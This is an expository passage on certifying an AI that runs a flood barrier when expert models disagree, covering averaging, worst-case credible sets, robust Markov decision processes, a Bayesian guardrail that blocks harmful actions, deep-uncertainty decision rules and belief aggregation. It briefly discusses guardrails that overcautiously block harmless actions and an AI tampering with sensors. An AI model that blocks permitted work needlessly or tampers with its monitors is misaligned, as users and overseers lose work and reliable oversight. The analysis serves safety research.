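Ray and colleagues' most consistent finding was that medians did better than means, because a few teams sometimes submitted wildly wrong forecasts. Taking the median would be dangerous for the barrier. The median of the three bounds is 0.6%, so the AI would pass, and it would still pass if model C's bound were 90%. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with removing outliers. Occasionally only one or two models correctly predicted exponential growth, and an automatic filter might have removed them.

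The Hub could also correct its methods within weeks. The barrier's evaluators may wait 20 years to learn how good their weights were, which is another reason for them to stay close to equal weights.

### What an average can hide

Suppose every model at another estuary puts the chance of a flood at 0.84%. The updated average for the barrier is also 0.84%, but about 60% of it comes from model C, which has only a tenth of the weight. A strict Bayesian who accepts the weights would say that the residents of both estuaries face the same risk, which is correct for a single decision that nobody can revise.

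The residents of the first barrier still have good reasons to want the separate figures. The AI would fail if C's weight rose from 10% to above about 13%. They might also ask for a five-year certificate and more measurements of the ice. Both requests would make less sense if the models agreed.

The disagreement matters even more if many places rely on the same models. If 100 barriers have the same three bounds, and the bounds are treated as probabilities, the expected number that flood is 0.84, just as it would be if every model gave 0.84%. But model C has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and if it is, about five barriers would flood. A government that pays for repairs would need to know that the risks are linked.

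When the models predict a quantity such as sea level, the linear pool preserves some information about their disagreement. *Forecast combinations* explains that the variance of the pooled forecast is the average of the models' own variances plus the variance between their central estimates, so the pooled range widens as the models move further apart. A single probability of a flood has no range, so it doesn't show how much the models disagree.

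An average is easiest to defend when the verdict doesn't depend on the exact weights. The specialists who disagree about storm surges produced bounds of 0.2% and 0.5%, and any weighted average of those is below 1%. An average is also defensible if strong evidence about the disputed process supports the weights and the people at risk accept them before anyone calculates the result. The ice dispute meets neither condition, because a small change in C's weight reverses the verdict and the available evidence provides little information about a collapse. The evaluators should still publish the average, with the three bounds and the weights beside it, so residents can see that the 0.84% includes a model with a proven bound of 5%.

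## Requiring the guarantee to hold under every credible model

Instead of combining the models, the barrier's evaluators can choose a *credible set* of models plausible enough that the guarantee must hold under each of them. The verifier then proves a separate bound under each model in the set, and the evaluators report the highest. If the set contains A, B and C, the reported bound is 5% and the AI fails. If it contains only A and B, the bound is 0.6% and the AI passes.

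If any model in the set is right, the true chance of a flood is no higher than the reported bound. An average doesn't guarantee this, because the chance could be as high as 5% under model C even if the average is 0.84%. With the bound, people still have to decide whether C belongs in the set, but they don't need to agree on whether it deserves a weight of 10% or 15%.

### How a verifier handles a set of models

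Verifiers often describe a system and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the possible actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. For the barrier, a state might combine the height of the sea with the position of the gates. Once the AI's policy fixes the actions, the verifier can work backwards from the end of the 20 years and calculate the chance of a flood from every earlier state.

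The calculation needs exact probabilities, which people rarely have, and *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) notes that the results are often highly sensitive to them. The usual remedy is a *robust* Markov decision process, which replaces each exact set of probabilities with a range of possible ones. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain it as a game. The AI chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the permitted probabilities that are worst for the AI. For the barrier, the verifier would calculate

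*F*(*s*) = max Σ *P*(*s*′) *F*(*s*′),

where *F*(*s*) is the worst-case chance of a flood starting from state *s*. The sum covers the possible next states *s*′, and the maximum is over all the probabilities *P* permitted for the AI's action in *s*.

In the simplest version, each probability lies in an interval. Suppose the AI orders the gates shut before a storm surge:

| Next state | Permitted probability | Chance of a flood from there | Nature's choice |
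|---|---|---|---|
| Gates shut | 95% to 99% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Gates partly shut | 0.5% to 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Gates stuck open | 0.1% to 1% | 60% | 1% |

The worst-case calculation starts with the lower end of every interval. These add up to 95.6%, leaving 4.4 percentage points to assign. The most dangerous state gets as many of these as its interval allows, then the next most dangerous, until none remain. The resulting chance of a flood is about 0.9%, compared with 0.2% in the best case the intervals allow.

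This adds little work to each step, and the model checkers PRISM and Storm can both do it. The method is fast because it can pick the worst-case probabilities for each state and action separately, a property called *rectangularity*. But these separate choices can combine into a model that nobody believes. Suppose one team thinks the gates jam in 4% of summer closures and 1% of winter ones, and another team thinks the reverse. If the gates close equally often in both seasons, both teams predict jams in 2.5% of closures. Intervals that cover both views also allow 4% in both seasons. The resulting bound is still valid, but it could lead to rejecting a barrier that both teams consider safe.

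The verifier can avoid such mixtures by keeping each model whole. In a *multi-environment* Markov decision process, the environment follows one complete model from a list throughout. A finished AI policy is easy to check this way, since three models need only three ordinary verifications.

Finding the best policy for a whole list of models is much harder. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding an optimal robust policy is NP-hard for general sets of probabilities, so the computing time probably becomes unmanageable in the worst cases. Suilen and colleagues report that even deciding whether some policy is certain to reach a goal under every model on a list is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still. The best policy may also need to remember the past, because past events are evidence about which model is right, and it may need to choose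 some actions at random. Residents might well object to a barrier that operates partly at random, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns that random choices can be hard to explain to the people who have to use a policy.

### The committee of the wise

Somebody has to choose the set of models that a verifier checks. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for choosing it. They want a guardrail that checks each action an AI is about to take and blocks it if the chance of harm is too high.

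In one thought experiment, a committee of wise people hold different theories about the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members average their estimates of the chance of harm, the others may outweigh the one who is right. If they adopt the highest estimate instead, they can be sure that the true chance is no higher.

Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues use Bayesian weights, like those in Bayesian model averaging. They rank the theories from the highest weight to the lowest and admit a theory if

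its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all the theories ranked above it),

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. A small α admits many theories, and an α of 1 admits only the top one.

Let *P*\* be the prior of the true theory, meaning its weight before any evidence, and let δ be the chance of error that people will accept. By their main theorem, if α < δ*P*\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the admitted theories, for any action at any time.

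The proof tracks the weight of the true theory as evidence arrives. Misleading observations can lower that weight, but on average 1/weight does not increase. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the weight ever falling below δ*P*\* is at most δ. As long as the weight stays above that level, it is also above α, so the true theory remains in the set and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

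The theorem does not require the observations to be independent of one another, so it can apply to an AI whose actions affect what it sees. It does require the true theory to be on the original list with a prior above zero, so it guarantees nothing if all three barrier models are wrong about the ice. It also assumes that someone can calculate the weights exactly.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations. It picks the theory whose weight multiplied by its predicted chance of harm is largest, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimate. With enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

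### Whether model C belongs in the set

Suppose the evidence gives models A, B and C the weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, as in the earlier example of Bayesian averaging with equal priors. Model A is always in the set. Model B has a weight of 0.4 out of a running total of 0.9, so it stays in the set unless α exceeds 0.44. Model C has a weight of 0.1 out of a running total of 1, so it drops out if α exceeds 0.1.

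With equal priors, *P*\* is one third, so the theorem applies only if δ is more than three times α. To exclude C, the evaluators would need an α above 0.1 and so a δ above 0.3. The theorem would then give less than 70% confidence that the set always contains the right model. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α has to be below 0.0167, so C stays in the set and the bound stays at 5%.

The choice of α may look like a technical detail, but it decides whose model counts. A developer who prefers 0.11 and a resident who prefers 0.01 can agree about every observation and every proof and still reach opposite verdicts. (The simpler rule would not help the developer either. The product of weight and bound is 0.1% for A, 0.24% for B and 0.5% for C, so it also selects C.)

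The developer might try giving C a lower prior. If C's prior were 10% and A and B shared the rest equally, the same evidence would leave C with a weight of only 2.4%. But a lower prior also tightens the condition on α. If C is in fact right, the theorem would still guarantee only less than 76% confidence after excluding it. The guaranteed confidence depends on how far the evidence has lowered C's weight relative to its prior.

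More evidence could settle whether C belongs in the set. If a second independent observation favoured the models in the same ratio as the first, C's weight would fall to 2.4%, and C would stay in at 95% confidence. A third would reduce it to 0.5% and remove C, and the bound would drop to 0.6%. This is an advantage over a fixed list, because a model can be dropped for a reason that everyone accepted beforehand. The advantage is small if the available observations don't bear on ice collapse.

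### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the average reward. An AI treats each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory, starts with equal weights on all of them, and learns about the hidden list from the rewards it receives. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable arms are the most dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

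A guardrail that averaged the theories prevented all explosions when it had a strict limit on estimated harm, but allowed many under a looser limit. The worst-case guardrail's performance depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the set of theories was large and the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the AI rarely blew up the machine but also earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes slightly better or worse.

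This is discouraging because, with 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem requires an α below about 0.005% for 95% confidence. The guarantee is therefore strong only where the set is likely to be very large. In practice, estimates made with larger values of α overstated the danger more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe actions. For actions with an actual 50% chance of an explosion, estimates made with a large α usually understated the danger.

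A toy machine is weak evidence of how often a worst-case rule would block a useful system in the real world. Bengio and colleagues put excessive caution first on their list of open problems, since a simple theory might fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. They also warn that the credible set is much harder to approximate than the weights alone.

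A large set of theories helps with one problem that averaging over theories handles badly. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. The two fit the data equally well until the sensors fail or somebody tampers with them. If α is small enough, both stay in the set, and an AI that guards against the worst case would avoid tampering with the sensors.

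The guardrail also needs a limit on acceptable harm, which no theorem can supply. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a related guardrail that withholds an AI's output if it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above those of doing nothing. The paper leaves the acceptable increase for people to decide. People should also choose α, which determines the acceptable chance of ignoring the right model.

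### Decision rules for deep uncertainty

*Deep uncertainty* exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the possible outcomes. This standard definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing under deep uncertainty.

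Bradley, Helgeson and Hill explain in *Climate Change Assessments* why such rules may be needed. Many people would rather bet on a coin that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses than on one they know nothing about, even if they would give both a one-half chance of heads. Standard decision theory cannot accommodate that preference, because it compares actions only by their average value under a single set of probabilities.

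The rules can give different advice about the barrier. Suppose that a flood would cost £1 billion, and that the town can let the AI run the barrier, keep a human crew, or spend £40 million on higher walls. Treating the bounds as probabilities, the expected losses in millions of pounds might be:

| Option | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs the barrier | 2 | 6 | 50 |
| Human crew | 5 | 12 | 70 |
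| Higher walls | 41 | 41 | 45 |

With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the AI's average loss is £8.4 million and the walls' is £41.4 million, so averaging favours the AI.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maxmin expected utility* in 1989. It judges each action by its lowest expected value under any set of probabilities that the decision-maker accepts:

*V*(*f*) = min EU*ₚ*(*f*),

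where EU*ₚ*(*f*) is the expected utility of action *f* under probabilities *p*. The worst case is £50 million for the AI, £70 million for the crew and £45 million for the walls, so the rule favours the walls. It ignores the fact that the walls cost about £35 million more than the AI under B and £39 million more under A. Bradley and colleagues consider the rule "arguably too cautious" for this reason. One variant takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, the AI would score 26 and the walls 43, and the AI would win.

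*Smooth ambiguity aversion*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, takes every model into account but gives extra importance to bad results:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *w*ᵢ φ(EUᵢ(*f*)),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of model *i* and φ is a curve that penalises large losses more than proportionally. If the evaluators square the losses before averaging them, the AI's prospects are as bad as a certain loss of about £16 million, instead of £8.4 million. The AI still wins. This is less extreme than looking only at the worst case, but it needs the weights that the parties could not agree on.

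*Robust decision making*, which Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, uses models to test each plan against many possible futures and find the conditions under which it does badly. Analysts then revise the plan and test it again. They often compare plans by *regret*, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. The AI's regret is zero under A and B, and £5 million under C. The walls' regret is zero under C, but £39 million under A. A planner who wants to minimise the largest regret would choose the AI, although maxmin expected utility favours the walls.

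Repeated testing could also suggest a better plan, such as letting the AI run the barrier while acquiring the land and permits for higher walls, then building the walls if satellites detect the ice retreating rapidly. Planners call this kind of sequence an *adaptation pathway*. It works only if the warning comes early enough to build the walls before the flood.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

None of these rules determines how large the set of models should be. The philosopher and economist Brian Hill proposed in 2013 that its size should depend on the stakes. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Both can involve a small, poorly known chance of a bad outcome. It seems reasonable to be more careful about the plant, but if every gain and loss from it were 100,000 times as large as on the bus, the standard theory and maxmin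 expected utility would each give the same advice in both cases.

In Hill's proposal, scientists arrange probability estimates in nested sets. The innermost set contains their best estimates, and each larger set adds less plausible ones, so people can be more confident that it contains the truth. The decision-maker chooses the smallest set that gives enough confidence for the stakes, then applies a rule such as maxmin expected utility to it.

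For the barrier, the sets might be {A}, then {A, B}, then {A, B, C}. The evaluators might use the middle set if the barrier protected only grazing land, but they would use the largest if it protected a city. Under the middle set, the AI's worst case is £6 million and the walls are a poor investment. The cut-off α in Bengio and colleagues' rule could also depend on the stakes. With equal priors, a confidence level of 65% allows an α of 0.11, which excludes C, while 99% requires an α of about 0.003 or less.

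The proposal also separates scientific judgements from decisions about caution. Scientists rank the models, and the people who bear the risk decide how much confidence a given stake requires. Maxmin expected utility combines these judgements, since a small set of models can reflect either strong evidence or a high tolerance for risk. Smooth ambiguity aversion separates them but needs precise weights, whereas Hill's proposal needs only a ranking. The assembly of residents and taxpayers proposed earlier could set the required confidence.

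Bradley and colleagues applied the idea to the IPCC, which attaches qualitative levels of confidence to many of its probabilities. They recommend answering the same question at several confidence levels. In their illustration, scientists might have medium confidence that the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C is less than 10%, and high confidence that it is less than 20%. A reader with more at stake could use the 20% figure. They also want policymakers to help choose the confidence levels at the start of an assessment.

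Confidence has no common scale, as Bradley and colleagues acknowledge, so one group's "high" may be another's "medium". Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018) published a version for climate scientists in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* later argued that the IPCC could not apply it coherently and that it might mislead readers. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) defended it as an incremental way to make the IPCC's language more consistent. The difficulty over language is smaller for the barrier, where the sets are short lists of named models and everyone can see which ones a bound covers.

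### Keeping the answers apart

Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy, argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts should resist pressure to reduce uncertain knowledge to a single recommendation. He cited 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Individual studies often gave narrow ranges, but together they gave policymakers no clear answer, so anyone who relied on just one would have been too confident.

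Stirling recommends *plural and conditional* advice, which sets out several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions and values behind each. For the barrier, the evaluators would report a bound of 0.6% if A or B is right and 5% if C is right, and explain what each model assumes about the ice. The regulator would then have to defend its choice in public instead of attributing it to science.

Plural advice lets politicians pick the answer they like, but they can also do that by picking the experts, as the history of the Climate Working Group shows. A choice between published alternatives is easier to see. Plural advice also doesn't prevent a decision. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted and still sets a single rate.

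The IPCC has tried something similar with sea level. In its sixth assessment, it based its main projections on two large comparisons of ice-sheet models, whose results it gave medium confidence. It then produced a wider set of projections that added the 2018 survey of ice experts and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. It gave this set low confidence because there was little evidence or agreement about the added processes. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains how the IPCC arrived at this arrangement.

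Within each set, the IPCC drew a *probability box*, an outline that contains all the probability distributions, instead of averaging them. The main "likely" range runs from the lowest 17th percentile in the set to the highest 83rd percentile. Under every distribution in the set, the true value therefore has at least a 66% chance of falling inside the range. The width of the box also shows how much the distributions differ.

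Models can disagree so widely that their ranges do not overlap. For the year 2300, with very high emissions, the model with collapsing ice cliffs gave a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. A weighted average of their central estimates could easily have fallen in the gap between the two ranges.

Kopp and colleagues trace the design to misunderstandings of earlier reports. In its first three assessments, the IPCC treated a rapid collapse in West Antarctica as improbable, although scientists did not really know how probable it was. In the fifth, in 2013, it warned in the text and table notes that a collapse could add several tenths of a metre to the likely range. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that had used the fifth assessment's figures without guidance from an IPCC author. Four of the five treated the likely range as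 having a 90% probability, although the IPCC meant about 66%. Four tried to allow for a larger contribution from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as a reason.

The sixth assessment therefore includes the disputed projections alongside the others in the main tables and figures of the sea-level chapter and the technical summary. The summary for policymakers shows them as a dashed line, labelled as an unlikely but severe possibility. In an earlier state assessment, Maryland's scientists had instead moved the less certain projections from a table into the text because they worried that readers would trust both sets equally.

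Kopp and colleagues had all worked with the IPCC, so they are not neutral judges of its design. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out whether the design changes what planners do. Some planners already adjust their assumptions to the stakes, much as Hill suggests. California's 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile for projects where planners had little aversion to risk, and an extreme scenario where their aversion was very high.

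The word "confidence" could mislead residents if the barrier's evaluators copied the IPCC's labels. The IPCC gives its wider range *low* confidence because the evidence for the added processes is weak, whereas Hill's scheme gives a wider set *higher* confidence because it is more likely to contain the truth. A resident who reads "5% (low confidence)" may conclude that the figure is probably wrong and ignore it. "At most 5%, even if tall ice cliffs collapse" would be clearer.

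### Does a fringe model get a veto?

The most serious objection to worst-case guarantees is that one implausible model can determine the result. If someone adds a model D with a bound of 60%, the reported bound becomes 60%, however good the evidence for the other three. In a weighted average, D would have little effect if its weight were tiny. John Broome, a philosopher who has written on climate policy, advises decision-makers to stick with expected values, which he calls "very well founded", and to do their best with the probabilities they have.

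A credible set includes only the proposed models that meet the entry rules and retain enough weight as evidence arrives. If D predicts the tides badly, its weight will soon fall below the cut-off.

But D could also be a copy of model A with one added assumption, that a huge ice sheet will collapse in ten years. It would fit every past observation as well as A does, so existing data could not lower its weight relative to A's. Only its prior and the entry rules could keep it out. The evaluators would have to judge whether any physical mechanism supports the collapse, and people can dispute that scientific judgement. Worst-case guarantees therefore depend more than averages do on the rules for admitting models.

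A developer could also try to manipulate the cut-off in the other direction, by persuading the evaluators to replace C with ten slightly different versions that split its prior equally. Each version would have a weight of about 1%, so a fixed cut-off of 1.6% would remove them all. The theorem does not justify removing them, because each version's prior is also only a tenth of C's. The evaluators should fix the confidence level instead of α, and recalculate α from the smallest prior whenever the list changes. At 95% confidence, α would then be below 0.17%, and all ten versions would be kept.

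Another objection is that a rule this strict would block useful systems. In the barrier example, the human crew does worse than the AI under all three models, and a higher sea endangers the town whoever operates the gates. If the regulator rejects the AI because of model C and keeps the crew, it increases the risk of a flood under every model. A cautious regulator should ask for worst-case bounds on the alternatives as well as on the AI. It might then decide to use the AI and build the walls, or to use the AI until the walls are ready. Calling the AI "safe" would still be wrong, because it would not have met the 1% limit under C.

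A guardrail that blocks individual actions raises a similar problem. In the slot-machine experiment, the game ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. A flood barrier can't stop this way, because its gates must be in some position when the surge arrives. The operators would need a fallback with its own bounds under the same models.

The five-year guarantee suggested earlier would also make a veto less likely. Kopp and colleagues note that sea-level projections disagree less over the next few decades than over longer periods, so real projections for a 20-year barrier might differ less than A, B and C do. Suppose the verifier proves five-year bounds of 0.04%, 0.1% and 0.2% under A, B and C. If the five-year limit is 0.25%, a quarter of the original 1%, the AI passes under every model, including C. At each renewal, the evaluators could revise the set of models, and the regulator could refuse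 to renew if the worst-case bound had risen above the limit.

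## When the parties disagree about values as well as facts

The arrangement proposed for the barrier separates facts from values by having evaluators judge the models and an assembly set the standard of evidence. This works if the parties agree either about the facts or about which outcomes are good and bad. If they agree on neither, a group that settles the facts first and then applies its values may reject a plan that every member wants.

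### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1,

so both prefer to fight. But one of them will win and the other will die, so their total is −4 whatever happens. If they shared any belief about who was the better shot, at least one of them would back out.

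The *Pareto principle* in economics requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Here it would make society prefer the duel. But the two men agree on the duel because their disagreement about who will win offsets their disagreement about who should. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that society shouldn't use this agreement to justify the duel, though they don't argue that society should stop it.

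An AI system could win approval in the same way. Suppose two towns lie on the open coast, outside the flood barrier, and an AI would close the gates more often than the human crew does. Closing them pushes the surge toward one of the towns. One model of the currents predicts that the water goes to the northern town, and another predicts the southern. A better-run barrier would bring each town £10 million in trade, but the town in the water's path would lose £50 million even after counting that gain. Each town is 85% sure that the water will go to the other. Each therefore expects to gain £1 million and votes for the AI, although together they are certain to lose £40 million.

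The economist Philippe Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement on a choice but not on the reasons for it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end an old way of life that they dislike. The others want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to that way of life, which they love. An outside body deciding on the citizens' behalf has only their reasons to go on, and those reasons conflict. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives the body no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

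This can happen even when everyone is rational, and it isn't rare. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of rational choice, two people will agree spuriously about infinitely many choices if they assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

### Why a better averaging rule would not help

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group that derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its values only from its members' values, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. The group is required to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose one option when every member prefers another. The paper proves that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, which takes the group's probabilities from a single member,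 can meet these conditions.

The duel shows why, because a rule that looks only at beliefs has to fix the group's probability without knowing what depends on it. If two members give an event 85% and 15%, and the group settles on anything in between, there are always stakes at which both members want to bet even though the group's probability implies an expected loss for each. At 50%, each duellist's expected payoff is −2, so no way of weighing the two men's interests can favour the duel they both want.

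Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, published in its final form in 1995, reached a similar result for a single group whose beliefs and values are fixed. He showed that the group's probabilities have to be a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, and its *utilities*, the numbers that express how much it values each outcome, a weighted combination of theirs. For two members, the group therefore judges an option by the product

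(*v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂) × (*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂),

where *p*₁ and *u*₁ are the first member's probabilities and utilities, *p*₂ and *u*₂ are the second's, and the *v*s and *w*s are weights. Multiplying this out gives terms in *p*₁*u*₁ and *p*₂*u*₂, which judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It also gives terms in *p*₁*u*₂ and *p*₂*u*₁, which judge one person's interests by the other's beliefs. The members don't use these mixed terms when they form their own preferences, so a group that respects every unanimous preference can't use them either. In general, they vanish only if one member has all the weight in both brackets.

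Mongin found that a weak version of the Pareto principle allows only forms of dictatorship. No rule satisfies the strong version, under which one member's preference decides if the others are indifferent. The results don't apply if all members have the same probabilities or the same utilities, and there are exceptions when one member's probabilities or utilities are an exact mixture of the others'. The evaluators can therefore average beliefs without this problem if everyone affected stands to lose the same things in a flood.

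According to Mongin, most writers would give up the Pareto principle rather than the group's consistency. Gilboa and his co-authors cite Howard Raiffa, who took the same view of expert advice in 1968. Raiffa noticed that all of a decision-maker's experts may prefer one option while the averages of their probabilities and utilities favour another, and he trusted the averages. Trusting the averages seems right for the two towns. But it means that a regulator who keeps facts and values separate may have to refuse a system that every party has asked for. The regulator should warn the parties of this before they vote.

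### When agreement should count

Several economists have tried to keep the sensible part of the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They proved that a group follows this rule exactly when its probabilities and its utilities are both weighted combinations of its members'. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. Suppose one prize is given if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Every member is indifferent to swapping the prizes, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it must also give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities.

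The result supports linear pooling. If the regulator weights the two towns' beliefs equally, it calculates an expected loss of £20 million for each town and rejects the AI.

However, people can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball in private from an urn in which few of the balls are white, say 10%, and then put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks the total will be even only if the other person drew one too, and so answers 10%. If both answer 10%, any average of their answers is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white balls and that the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem, known as "complementary ignorance", as an objection to the rule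 of Gilboa and his co-authors. The two people would correct their answers if they told each other what they had drawn, which is a good reason to make experts share their evidence before anyone averages their answers.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a different test. A unanimous preference counts only if some set of probabilities would justify everyone's preference if they all held it. The test allows trade based on different tastes, which cannot be wrong, but not trade that depends on incompatible beliefs, since somebody may be mistaken. The duel fails because each man would need at least a five-in-six chance of winning, which they cannot both have. The vote of the two towns also fails. The test is lenient because nobody has to believe the shared probabilities, so a dangerous AI could pass just because everyone would gain from it under some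 far-fetched model.

Brunnermeier and his co-authors proposed a much stricter criterion in 2014, which prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every plausible belief. They counted all the members' beliefs, and every mixture of them, as plausible. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that this criterion leaves some policies unranked. The criterion does rule against the duel, because the duel lowers the men's total under every plausible belief.

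*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) allows each person to find several models plausible. A person *unambiguously* prefers an option that is better under all of them. If a group has to follow every unambiguous preference that its members share, it may use only the models that all of them find plausible. In the paper's example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under some European policy at 10 to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40 to 60%. The European Commission would have to use 40 to 50%. If the ranges did not overlap, it would have to ignore one of the governments. Likewise, a party that believes in exactly one model must either have no weight or be a dictator who imposes that model on everyone.

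Danan and colleagues also study a weaker principle, which respects agreement only on choices where everyone values the possible outcomes the same way. The group may then use any model that at least one member finds plausible, or any mixture of such models. The Commission could use anything from 10 to 60%, even if the French range shrank to 10 to 30%.

The stronger principle would be dangerous in the barrier example. Suppose the developer finds models A and B plausible, and the residents find B and C plausible. Only B is on both lists, so the bound is 0.6% and the AI passes. The developer would have excluded model C just by refusing to believe it. The weaker principle keeps C available, and it suits a case where everyone prefers no flood to a flood. But it specifies only which models a group may use, not which it must use, so the evaluators would still need a rule for the credible set.

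### One AI for several principals

Another approach keeps the Pareto principle but gives up a single group belief. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers an AI that serves several people or institutions, called its *principals*. Critch hoped that better ways of sharing control would make countries more willing to build a powerful AI together instead of racing each other. The principals want a *Pareto-optimal* plan, meaning one that can't be made better for one principal without making it worse for another, as each judges it by their own beliefs.

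*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights cannot offer them both 27, because the value it puts on each way of dividing the cake does not depend on the colour.

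Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal plan has to choose, at every step, the action that maximises

*w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the principals' starting weights, and *P*₁(*o*) and *P*₂(*o*) are the probabilities they gave to everything the AI has observed so far. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the values each principal expects from the action under their own beliefs. The formula avoids the impossibility results because it has no mixed terms.

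The proof starts from the fact that a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of the utility each principal expects at the outset. One can treat the weights as the chances of an imaginary coin toss that decides both whose beliefs are correct and whose goals count. An AI that cannot see the result of the toss has to infer it from what it observes. By Bayes's rule, each observation shifts the odds toward the principal who thought it more likely.

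For example, two principals start with equal influence, and the AI observes an event to which one assigned a probability of 80% and the other 20%. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and rescaling these to sum to one gives 0.8 and 0.2. A second event of the same kind would make the split about 94% to 6%. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian model averaging, except that the weights here determine whose interests the AI serves as well as which model to believe.

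In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the AI to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. On a lake without slips, the AI set off toward goal 2, but turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. On a slippery lake, the AI's first move slipped, and the first principal immediately lost all influence because they had believed a slip was impossible.

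### Whether the bet is fair

A plan like this is in effect a bet between the principals, and the argument for it is that they all prefer it when they sign up. But the cake bet is a milder form of the duel. It fails the no-betting test, and under any shared belief about the colour it lowers Alice and Bob's expected total from 40 to 30, though these flaws hardly matter when the loser only goes without cake.

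The theorem assumes that the principals know the plan and each other's beliefs, and still disagree. But a town that signs a long technical agreement may not realise that its future influence depends on how well its model predicts compared with the other parties' models. It may also be unable to afford good models, and influence would then shift to whoever employs the better scientists.

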